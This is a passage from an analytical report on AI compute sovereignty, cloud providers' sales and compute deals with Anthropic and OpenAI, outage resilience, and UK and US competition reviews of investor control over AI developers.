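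A country can lose access to AI models even if nobody means to harm it. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis points out that American users lost the models too, so the US government probably wasn't targeting Europe. He thinks officials framed the order in terms of foreigners because export control was the only legal tool they could use immediately. But he accepts that one government's decision was enough to take the models from everyone.

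Countries have also had less dramatic problems. According to Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, and OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK project without a government order. Barczentewicz (2026), who opposes strict sovereignty rules, writes in *Build AI, Don't Block Access* that AI developers and large cloud providers have reserved so much capacity years ahead that European buyers must accept the market price.

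European cloud companies make the argument too, though they would gain business if governments accepted it. In March 2026 the heads of 25 of them wrote to Virkkunen through their trade association. CISPE's *Joint Call for a Sovereign and Resilient European Cloud Policy* (2026) warned against "sovereignty washing", or selling a service as independent when a foreign company still controls it. According to Barczentewicz, the executives wanted governments to reserve part of their cloud spending for European providers.

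### Four kinds of control

When a country wants control over its compute, it might mean control over where the data centre is, who owns it, who supplies its chips or which law binds the provider. A government can inspect a data centre on its own territory and, in an emergency, seize it. The owner decides which customers to serve first. The chip supplier decides whether the data centre can expand. The law determines which governments can order the provider to hand over data or stop serving a customer.

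Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), separate the first three. They studied nine cloud providers from the United States, China and Europe that together hold about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the nine ran 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and that 132 of these, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Brazil was the only one of those countries in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to inference.

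33 countries had AI compute on their territory, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had compute that was also domestically owned. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, so requiring a domestic chip supplier would probably rule out the European countries as well. The researchers acknowledge that the study left out smaller local providers. It also counts regions, which gives a small site the same weight as a huge one.

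Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, weighted data centres by investment instead. They searched news, government announcements and industry reports for 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. They recorded the nationality of each operator, the company that runs the site or provides cloud services from it. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the value. For projects with a reported AI use, the figures were 27% and 56%.

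The researchers couldn't identify an operator for 36% of the total value, so the American share of the projects they found could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The data probably miss many Chinese projects, which would overstate the American share. They also stop in the third quarter of 2024, and investment is only a rough guide to the number of chips.

An operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies abroad as well as over activity on its territory. A data centre that AWS runs in Frankfurt is subject to both German and US law. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from an American provider even if it stores the data in another country.

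A domestic owner reduces this exposure but may not end it. Barczentewicz cites *King v. OVH*, in which a European company faced a Canadian order to produce data it held in the EU.

The Commission's bill would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, which roughly follow these distinctions. ITPro's *The EU is charting a course to digital independence* lists them:

- Level 1 requires the provider to store and process data in the EU.
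- Level 2 adds independence from foreign states and openness about software suppliers.
- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, although the Commission can recognise some foreign providers.
- Level 4 adds full control over the software supply chain.

The large American clouds can generally meet level 1 already and might reach level 2. Agence Europe reported that, according to the Commission's assessment, providers with a parent company outside the EU cannot meet levels 3 and 4. Mondaq attributes this restriction to the CLOUD Act.

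The levels barely cover chips, but Virkkunen told reporters that suppliers for critical contracts would have to use both hardware and software made in the EU. That looks unrealistic for advanced AI. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors, according to *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026). The bill was still a proposal in November, when the European Parliamentary Research Service last updated its summary, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

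### Running a foreign model on local machines

A country without a frontier AI developer can ask a foreign developer to run its models there. Since 5 October 2026, customers in India have been able to use Claude through Amazon Bedrock on servers in India. Business Standard's *Anthropic brings in-country Claude inference to India via Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 among the available models, but not Fable, Anthropic's more capable line. Sandeep Dutta, who heads AWS in India and South Asia, said that for some regulated companies the location of data determines whether AI "stays confined to pilots or reaches full production".

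The arrangement changes the first kind of control, location. A bank's requests no longer leave India, which helps it satisfy its regulators, and answers may arrive faster. The other three kinds do not change. AWS still owns the service, the chips are still American designs, and US law still binds both AWS and Anthropic. The June order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so a server in Mumbai would not have protected an Indian customer. A copy of Claude's weights must now be in India, but AWS holds it. The Indian government could keep using it only by seizing the machines and getting them to work without AWS.

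On 2 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic offered to install Claude in customers' own data centres. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that the customer supplies the building, power and network connection. AWS installs, operates and maintains the system, which uses Trainium or Nvidia chips. Akbank, a Turkish bank, already uses it for customer support and risk management.

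This is a more complete change of location, because the requests never leave the bank's premises. AWS would still have to obey a US order to hand over Akbank's requests, but it says its staff have no access to what the machines process. If that is right, it would have little to hand over.

The customer has much less protection against losing the service. If the US government told AWS and Anthropic to stop serving Turkish companies, Akbank would still have the machines in its building, but AWS could no longer maintain them or supply new models. The installed model might keep running, depending on how AWS had built the system and on the terms of the order.

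A third approach is to have a local company run an American provider's technology. S3NS, which the French company Thales controls, runs a cloud built on Google's technology, and Bleu does the same with Microsoft's. Local operation makes it harder for US authorities to demand data. But Google and Microsoft still supply the software, so a US ban on updates would eventually cause problems for both clouds.

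The Commission accepted this compromise for some of its own computing. In April 2026 it awarded four contracts for sovereign cloud services, one of them to a group that uses S3NS (European Commission, 2026). Barczentewicz reports that this group got a lower sovereignty rating than the other three, whose services no outside party was supposed to be able to block.

| Arrangement | Location | Owner or operator | Chip supplier | Law that binds the provider |
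|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in India through Bedrock | India | AWS | American | Indian and US |
| Claude on the customer's premises | Customer's building | Customer owns the site; AWS operates the system | American | Local and US, though AWS says it can't see the data |
| S3NS or Bleu | France | French company with American technology | Mostly American | French and EU; US law still binds the technology supplier |
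| Open-weight model on a domestic cloud | Home country | Domestic company | Mostly American | Mainly domestic |

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that American companies' sovereignty products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence". They note that Microsoft and AWS have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. The companies would have little reason to promise this if such an order were impossible. The most independent American products are clouds with no connection to the provider's network, and their users are mainly military and intelligence agencies.

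### What countries can build themselves

Some 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, according to Brookings, a think tank in Washington. One option is to support domestic cloud companies, which changes the owner and most of the legal exposure, but the quality is often lower. The consultancy SemiAnalysis ranks providers of AI computing by reliability, network performance and storage speed. Barczentewicz found that its top three tiers include only three EU companies and only one of the European Commission's four winning bidders. He expects that a European developer forced to move down a tier would lose months of engineering time.

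Governments can also provide compute themselves. The EU is setting up AI factories and larger gigafactories, which are computing centres for researchers and businesses. Its bill aims to triple data centre capacity in five to seven years. Public bodies could share their own servers through a new EuroCloud Federation, charging one another no more than cost. The Commission could also buy cloud services and AI systems for several countries at once. These measures would make better use of public money, but sharing servers doesn't create a cluster that can train a frontier model.

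The Commission's wider technology package calls for about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment over ten years, but according to Nolan, the Commission has not decided how to finance it. That sum has to cover chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and software for the whole EU, yet it is less than twice what OpenAI has promised to spend on Azure.

A more modest plan would be to keep enough compute for emergencies. *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that countries should pool the minimum needed to make their "dependence reversible", without trying to own the whole supply chain. They would also need a model that no foreign company could switch off.

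Open-weight models meet that need because a government that has downloaded the weights can keep using them. A small agency could run a copy on a few chips in an emergency, but serving a whole country would take many more. Many of the strongest open models come from China, so a country might replace one foreign developer with another, although the new developer could withhold only future versions.

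How much a country loses by using a weaker model depends on the work. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify an all-out race. Barczentewicz agrees that open models suit many specialised tasks, but thinks the gap at the frontier is large and growing. He cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the best models can bring users gains worth five to ten times their price. To judge that loss, a government would need to know how much of the gain users would keep with a cheaper open model, which the estimate doesn't show.

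### Dependence in the other direction

American companies depend on other countries too, notably the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for chips and the machines that make them. Brookings (2026) finds such choke points at every layer of AI, from minerals to skilled workers. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries identify what they rely on, buy from a wider range of suppliers and agree on technical standards that make switching easier.

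This mutual dependence is uneven. If ASML stopped selling machines to chipmakers, the machines already in factories could keep working for some time, whereas a developer can switch off a model within hours. Only a few countries have a company like ASML. Brazil and South Africa host AI data centres, but the companies that own them could serve most of their customers from elsewhere.

Customers have some power because they pay. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that using unilateral control might give the United States more leverage at first but could push allies to rely less on American AI. The threat of losing customers is probably better at discouraging high prices than at discouraging an order that officials think national security requires.

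Critics of sovereignty programmes also say that duplicating what others already do well is wasteful. Hawkins and colleagues note that attracting data centres to a country makes its supply of compute more secure but uses more energy, water and land. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. Christakis similarly argues that European banks and hospitals would be easier to attack if they gave up the models that are best at finding software flaws.

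Barczentewicz makes the most detailed economic case. He expects advanced chips, memory and packaging to remain scarce through at least 2027, so a rule excluding foreign providers would take compute away from Europeans without creating any. His employer, the International Center for Law & Economics, receives money from companies on both sides of the issue.

His argument is persuasive against a general ban, but he wrote two weeks before the Commission published its bill, which is much narrower. The Commission expects only about 1% of public services to need the strictest level, and about 90% of public cloud contracts would stay open to all suppliers. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who leads a campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble". Most European users would lose little under the bill, but most would also remain as dependent as they are now.

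Barczentewicz would rather have the EU build more data centres, with faster permits and more electricity. The chip shortage limits that plan too, because European builders would order from the same suppliers as the American clouds, which ordered first.

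## Does selling on several clouds make a developer less dependent?

A developer relies on the major clouds to reach customers and get compute. It depends on a particular cloud to the extent that losing that cloud's sales or machines would seriously damage it. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which the company had to describe its suppliers, contracts and risks to investors before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic published the statement on 26 October and amended it in November. Reuters had seen a confidential draft in September, so some figures still in circulation are out of date.

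### Sales through the clouds

Sales through the clouds made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Total revenue also grew quickly, so cloud sales rose from about $4.5 million in 2023 to about $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore became much more dependent on the clouds as a group while it was adding more of them. The share has barely risen since 2025, even though Azure now sells Claude too.

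Anthropic's dependence on any one cloud is harder to judge, because it gives a single combined figure for all of them. If each of the three accounted for 16% of revenue, Anthropic could lose one and still have 84%, plus any revenue from customers who moved to another cloud or bought directly. If AWS alone accounted for 40%, a small amount of revenue through Azure would offer little protection against losing AWS.

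### What happens to $100 of cloud sales

In 2025, clouds kept about $16 of every $100 that customers spent on Claude through them. Reuters calculated this from roughly $351 million of fees on $2.16 billion of cloud sales.

The fee seems to have more than doubled since then. Haranas (2026) reports in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* that Anthropic's fees to channel partners were $2.7 billion higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The whole cost category that includes these fees, "sales, marketing, and partnerships", came to only $120 million in the first half of 2025, so the fees in the first half of 2026 were between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion. If all of that was for cloud sales, the clouds kept about $35 of every $100 in those sales.

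Fees rose by $341 million in 2025, so the same method gives a rough figure of $10 million for 2024.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud sales | $124 million | $2.16 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Fees to channel partners | About $10 million | $351 million | $2.7–2.8 billion |
| Fee per $100, if all of it was for cloud sales | $8 | $16 | $35 |

Some of the money probably went to other companies, since Anthropic's channel partners also include firms that help businesses install Claude. But if the clouds had still charged 16%, they would have received about $1.3 billion, leaving at least $1.4 billion for the other partners. That seems too much for them, given that Anthropic set aside an initial $100 million for all of 2026 to support such firms through its partner network.

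More likely, the clouds' own rate went up. Anthropic told investors that this category of costs could vary with the terms of its distribution deals "and the cost to deliver our intelligence service". The delivery cost would make sense as a factor if a cloud takes a share of what remains after the cost of running the model, rather than a share of the price. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that Anthropic had 12% of its revenue left after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 85% a year later. A cloud that took 41% of the remainder would have earned $35 per $100 in early 2026. It would have earned $16 in 2025 if the average remainder that year was about 40%, which is plausible. This is a guess about secret contracts, and it relies on costs for the whole company.

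Haranas writes that the $3.17 billion Anthropic spent in this category excludes its spending on cloud providers, but the passage he quotes as support is about the compute Anthropic rents from them. Reuters includes the fees for selling Claude in this category, and Hindustan Times lists the cloud providers among the partners that receive those fees. The 2026 rate is unresolved but probably nearer $35 than $16.

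The cloud may earn more from the same sale if it also supplies the machines. Running Claude for customers cost Anthropic about $15 per $100 of revenue in early 2026, so a cloud that both sold $100 of Claude and supplied the machines received about $50 at the higher rate. Anthropic pays no channel fee on direct sales, which gives it a strong reason to move willing customers to its own service.

Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the fee as a cost, which overstates the clouds' importance to its income. Subtracting fees at the higher rate lowers the clouds' share of revenue in early 2026 from 48% to about 38%.

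### Why the published totals differ

Press reports have put Anthropic's promised spending at $475 billion, $518 billion, up to $807 billion, and $895 billion. The totals differ mostly because they include different things.

The $518 billion figure comes from the September draft, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It covers six partners: Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion), the chip company Broadcom ($161.2 billion), xAI ($84.5 billion) and AMD (about $20 billion). Anthropic said that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. The first four partners also account for about 80% of the total.

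By October Anthropic had signed more contracts and enlarged others. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) still gives a lower figure than September's, at least $475 billion, because it counts only cloud computing purchases, not the Broadcom leases. Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion by including those leases, the AMD deal, and the $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for more of Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031.

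Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its amended filing of 2 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals with no fixed sum, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Those deals probably include the later TPU capacity. The named deals with stated sums add up to only about $640 billion, so some $250 billion must be for contracts that Anthropic did not describe individually.

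| Total | Basis | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn, October filing | Cloud computing from six suppliers, without chip leases |
| $518 billion | CNA, September draft | Six partners, including the Broadcom leases |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware, October filing | Every named deal, including estimates for later TPU capacity |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, November amendment | All signed commitments and leases, but not deals without a fixed sum |

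A later version of the filing raised the company's total to $900.9 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030 and only $69.8 billion within a year, though that is about as much as Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

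The minimum purchases matter more than any of the totals for dependence on the major clouds. In October, Anthropic had committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google through July 2033, $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft through May 2033. The November amendment raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion. If Anthropic buys less than it promised from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach, except that with Microsoft it can also cancel for capacity that never arrives.

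### More capacity, at a price

The clearest gain from using many suppliers is more compute. Anthropic says it has always had more demand than its machines could meet, and no single cloud has offered it enough. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, roughly half of the about $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that short-term capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. This extra cost was one of the main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Its long contracts make it harder to change suppliers, but they also protect it from these prices.

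Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that includes xAI, is the most striking example of flexible supply. The first reports put it at $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Over three years, that would be the $45 billion Jing cited. The companies then signed and enlarged several agreements between May and October 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic may now spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity over terms that run into 2029. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December.

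That is $37 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts. A company that rented out hardly any compute a year ago could therefore soon receive more from Anthropic each year than the three major clouds are guaranteed combined.

Anthropic can leave the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial periods end in January and March 2027, which is useful if demand falls or a cheaper supplier appears. But SpaceXAI can leave on the same terms, and its Grok models compete with Claude. If SpaceXAI wanted the chips back for Grok, Anthropic would have three months to replace a very large amount of compute. Google and Amazon also compete with Anthropic, but their contracts give it much more time.

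It is harder to tell how much bargaining power Anthropic has gained. In April it called AWS its primary provider for training and cloud services, yet its minimum purchases from Google are larger and run for less time. They come to nearly $17 billion a year, against $11 billion for Amazon, so Amazon can't assume it will get the next big order. But Anthropic can threaten to move only new orders, because it must pay for the ones it has already placed. The channel fees don't suggest much bargaining power either. If the clouds' share of each sale really rose to about 35%, it rose while Anthropic was selling through three competing clouds.

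### Several kinds of chip, mostly from one designer

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's processors, and has ordered AMD chips for 2027. It manages them as one pool and moves work to whichever chips suit the task. If Nvidia chips are scarce, for example, Anthropic can still grow by using TPUs.

Moving work within one chip family is fairly easy. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) described a million Trainium 2 chips that AWS ran for Anthropic in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Most of them processed customers' requests. In the evening, when demand fell, Anthropic used some for training, then paused the training the next day.

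Moving work to a different chip family takes longer, because engineers have to adapt the software and then check that the model's answers are still as good. Anthropic has already done this for three families, so it can move much faster than a developer that has used only one. It still warns investors that moving to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its compute use less efficient.

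Anthropic's suppliers are also less varied than the list suggests. In the Tom's Hardware tally, contracts for Google's TPUs come to $401 billion to $426 billion, a little over half of the total. Only part of that goes to Google Cloud. Another part, $161.2 billion, is rent for equipment that Broadcom leases to Anthropic as part of Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's plan to put chips in data centres that it rents. The plan should make the company less dependent on the clouds for hosting but more dependent on a chip that Google designed. TSMC also makes most of the chips, whoever designs them, and Anthropic says TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand.

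### Partners that see the prices and hold the money

The clouds can see some of Anthropic's prices. Anthropic warned investors that this could affect how much compute the clouds allocate to it and how hard they try to sell Claude, Reuters reported. A cloud that knows what a bank pays for Claude can offer the bank its own model for slightly less. Using three clouds makes Anthropic less vulnerable to unfair treatment by any one of them, but it also shows some of its prices to three competitors.

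The clouds also collect payments from customers. At the end of 2025, they accounted for 60% of the $909 million that customers still owed Anthropic, up from 42% a year earlier. That is more than their 47% share of sales, so payments from cloud customers seem to reach Anthropic later than those from direct customers. A dispute with one cloud could delay payment for work Anthropic has already done.

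Amazon may also be able to keep these payments to recover money it lent Anthropic. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, Amazon still holds $6.2 billion in Anthropic's convertible notes. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. The deduction could come from customers' payments if those agreements cover sales of Claude.

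Some partners are also large customers. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Microsoft and Meta spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have recently pushed their staff to use internal alternatives. Microsoft can therefore reduce its spending on Claude while Anthropic still owes it the full $44.9 billion. According to Kahn, many ordinary customers can also cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Customers' firm orders came to about $10.8 billion in June, a small fraction of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers.

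### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders cannot make the same calculations for it. Since October 2025 it has promised to spend $388 billion on Azure and AWS, compared with Anthropic's minimum of about $276 billion across all three major clouds. OpenAI has not said how much of its total it must pay regardless of use.

Selling on more clouds has probably increased OpenAI's independence more than Anthropic's, because OpenAI started from a worse position. Under its earlier terms with Microsoft, OpenAI received about $20 when a customer spent $100 on its models through Azure. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* says OpenAI counts only that $20 as revenue, which is why it complains that Anthropic inflates sales by counting the full $100. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue in April 2026. If that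 applies to ordinary Azure sales, as it seems to, OpenAI now earns nothing directly when a customer buys GPT from Microsoft.

A sale through AWS is worth more to OpenAI, even though about $20 of every $100 still goes to Microsoft. The AWS fee isn't public. If AWS charged the $16 that Anthropic paid on average in 2025, OpenAI would keep $64, and if it charged $35, OpenAI would keep $45. Each new cloud reduces OpenAI's reliance on Azure for customers, but for now OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft when it sells through other clouds.

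OpenAI probably relies less than Anthropic on the clouds for sales, since so many people pay for ChatGPT directly. But it relies on the clouds for compute at least as much as Anthropic does.

### When a cloud fails

Being able to get Claude or GPT on several clouds seems to protect a business that buys the model against an outage. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted Snapchat, Signal and many other services for much of the day. AWS traced it to an error in automated software that had left the network address of one of its databases blank. Other AWS services depended on that database, so the failure spread.

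Perplexity, an AI search company, also went down, although it offered models from several developers. If a company's website, customer records and sign-in system run on AWS and go offline, the company can't do much with a working copy of Claude on Google Cloud. The copy helps only if the rest of the application can also run elsewhere, or if only the model service has failed.

For a fault like this one, a second AWS region might have been enough, and it is usually easier to arrange than a second cloud. A second cloud helps more when a fault affects a provider everywhere. Nine days after the AWS outage, a faulty configuration change disrupted Azure services around the world. A company that could run everything on either cloud would have had one working during each outage.

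| What fails | Another region of the same cloud | The same model on another cloud | Another developer's model on the same cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region | Usually helps | Helps if the application can run there | Helps only if it runs in another region |
| A cloud's services worldwide | No help | Helps if the application can run there | No help |
| The developer withdraws the model | No help | No help | Helps if the new model does the job well enough |

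The last row describes June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most capable models everywhere. Customers with access to Claude on three clouds lost those models on all three.

A fault in Anthropic's systems could also affect Claude on more than one cloud at once, because Anthropic operates Claude on Azure and the developer-run versions on AWS and Google Cloud. A customer that uses one of these as its main service and another as its backup might lose both. The cloud-run version on Bedrock would be a safer backup because AWS operates it separately.

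Switching to a second cloud takes preparation. The customer needs an account there, permission to use the model, a security review and enough reserved capacity. Without reserved capacity, the customer would compete with everyone else switching at the same time for compute that is already scarce.

The second cloud may also lack tools or models the customer relies on. Google Cloud, for instance, still offers OpenAI's newest models only in private preview.

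Suppose a law firm uses GPT to summarise contracts. Each request contains the whole contract, so the firm can switch clouds between requests after changing some settings and checking the results. If it instead uses an agent that keeps its files and a record of finished steps on AWS, GPT on another cloud won't have access to that record. The firm would have to copy the record regularly and rebuild the agent's tools on the second cloud. The more a customer relies on such services, the less it gains from the same model being available on another cloud.

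### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful figures would be Anthropic's sales and channel fees for each cloud. They would show whether three clouds share the business or one dominates it, and whether a cloud with less of the business accepts a lower fee. The fee formula would show whether the clouds raised their prices in 2026 or earned more as Claude became cheaper to run. As a listed company, Anthropic will report its results regularly, but it may keep both the breakdown by cloud and the fee formula secret.

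For compute, investors would need to know what Anthropic pays each supplier for the same amount of work, and how quickly it can move a large job from one chip family to another. From early 2027, the SpaceXAI agreements could test how well Anthropic can replace a supplier. If either company gives notice and Anthropic replaces the capacity within 90 days, without rationing Claude or paying much more, its spread of suppliers will have worked. OpenAI has postponed its own listing to 2027, according to Hindustan Times, and its prospectus should allow a proper comparison with Anthropic.

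Without waiting for these disclosures, a customer can switch off its main cloud connection for an hour on a quiet day and see what still works.

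## Do investors gain control over developers, and have competition authorities found harm?

A cloud provider that owns part of a developer may be able to influence it, such as by discouraging a deal the developer wants to make. The provider controls the developer only if it can decide such matters itself. Harm to competition means that customers pay more or have worse products to choose from, and neither influence nor control proves it. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Neither the CMA nor the US Federal Trade Commission has ruled on whether the partnerships harm competition.

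### What the contracts gave the investors

The FTC staff report of January 2025 is still the best public evidence about the contracts. It draws on agreements and internal documents that the three cloud companies, OpenAI and Anthropic handed over by September 2024. FTC staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law. They also withheld confidential details, so they often attributed a term to "at least one" partnership without naming the companies.

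All three investors stood to profit if their developer grew. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a right to part of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion, before the October 2025 reorganisation gave it a stake of roughly 27%. Press reports cited by staff said the developers also shared revenue with their investors, including revenue from customers who bought directly from the developer. Some of the companies thought the cloud provider might eventually buy the developer outright, though others were less keen.

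The formal means of influence varied. At least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives advise the developer, and at least one entitled the provider to advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had the right to send an observer to OpenAI's board meetings until July 2024. Before that, one person had sat on both companies' boards for more than three years.

One provider had said publicly that its investment and the developer's promise to buy cloud services were separate deals, which different teams negotiated. The documents suggest a closer link, because one provider's list of reasons for its partnership began with the chance to win a large cloud commitment.

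Developers received discounts in return, some much larger than certain advertised ones. Google, for comparison, advertised about 56% off some AI machines for customers who committed for three years. But staff didn't know what other large customers had negotiated privately, so the discounts don't show that the providers favoured their partners.

Several partnerships gave the provider access to the developer's core technology, sometimes with the right to test or sell it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". In at least one partnership, the companies exchanged engineers, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. Developers also helped design the providers' custom AI chips. At least one provider wanted to prevent a major developer from training its models only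 on a competitor's chips.

At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance information. A provider can also see how much customers use each model in its own catalogue, including models from developers it has no partnership with. At least one provider compared the use of its own models with that of other companies' models and made business decisions on that basis, much as a shop that sells its own brand does. The staff report doesn't say whether any developer lost sales as a result.

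Staff also found signs that switching clouds can take more than a year. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

### Parity clauses in practice

Parity clauses, like the one that puts Azure first for OpenAI's products, are probably the contract terms that affect customers most directly. One provider told its staff that it had mainly asked to receive new models and updates as soon as the developer released them itself. It had also asked for equal features, prices and marketing, and equal pay for the salespeople who sold the model.

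According to the FTC, the developer in at least one partnership effectively could not release a new model through its own API before the model was on the partner's cloud. It also could not attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there.

A cloud provider has a fair reason to want such a clause. If it pays salespeople to explain a model to a bank, it doesn't want the bank to buy a newer version that only the developer sells. But requiring equal prices can also protect the provider's fee. Suppose a model costs $100 everywhere and the provider keeps $16 of each sale it makes. The developer could charge direct customers $90 and still earn more than the $84 it gets through the provider. If a clause forces it to cut the cloud price to $90 as well, it earns only about $76 on each cloud sale. The developer may therefore leave both prices at $100, which gives the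 provider less reason to lower its fee.

GPT-6 Astra reached Azure five days before AWS, as expected under the April 2026 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. That agreement goes further than the clause FTC staff described, because it puts Azure ahead of other clouds, while the clause only kept Azure level with OpenAI's own service.

Claude Fable 5.2 reached all three major clouds on its release day. A parity clause could explain this, but Anthropic may also have wanted to sell to as many customers as possible from the start. Features are less evenly available. On AWS and Azure, some come first, or exclusively, to particular versions of Claude. If Anthropic has promised any cloud equal features, it may be using those versions to keep the promise.

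### Which terms have ended

Microsoft and OpenAI have removed most of the publicly known restrictions between them, and Anthropic had fewer to remove. In 2024, neither Amazon nor Google had an exclusive right to supply Anthropic's compute or sell Claude, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024).

| Term | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Google with Anthropic |
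|---|---|---|
| Exclusive supply of compute | Relaxed in January 2025, ended in October 2025 | Not exclusive in 2024 |
| Exclusive right to sell the API through a cloud | Ended in April 2026 | Not exclusive in 2024 |
| Timing of releases | Azure first, with an exception | Unknown |
| Use of the developer's technology | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | Amazon could use Claude in its own services in 2024; other rights unknown |
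| Purchase commitment | $250 billion, agreed in October 2025 | At least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon |
| Right to be consulted | Unknown | Both investors had it in 2024; present terms unknown |
| Exchange of engineers and financial information | Unknown | Unknown |

The companies have said little about the terms that let a provider learn its partner's plans. Some of these terms may have lapsed, because private investors' special rights often end when a company lists on the stock market, as Anthropic did in November 2026. Two of the largest partnerships, between Amazon and OpenAI and between Microsoft and Anthropic, didn't exist when FTC staff collected documents.

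### The UK's tests for control

The CMA can review a deal as a merger only if the deal passes three tests. The first is that the investor gains some degree of control over the other company, or moves from a lower degree to a higher one. The lowest degree is material influence, the ability to affect the company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling interest.

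Under the second test, the company's UK turnover must exceed a threshold, which was £70 million in the Anthropic inquiries, or the two companies together must supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. Under the third, the CMA has four months to send a completed deal for an in-depth investigation, starting when the deal is completed or when the CMA learns the main facts, whichever is later.

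Competition authorities consider whether a deal substantially reduced competition only if it passes all three tests. None of the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic reached that question.

An investor can have material influence without any voting rights. The CMA also considers whether a developer depends so heavily on one company for compute, sales or money that the company can sway the developer's policy.

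### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. Microsoft learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did. Two days later, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman, and then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow him. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. OpenAI had announced Altman's return by the evening of 21 November.

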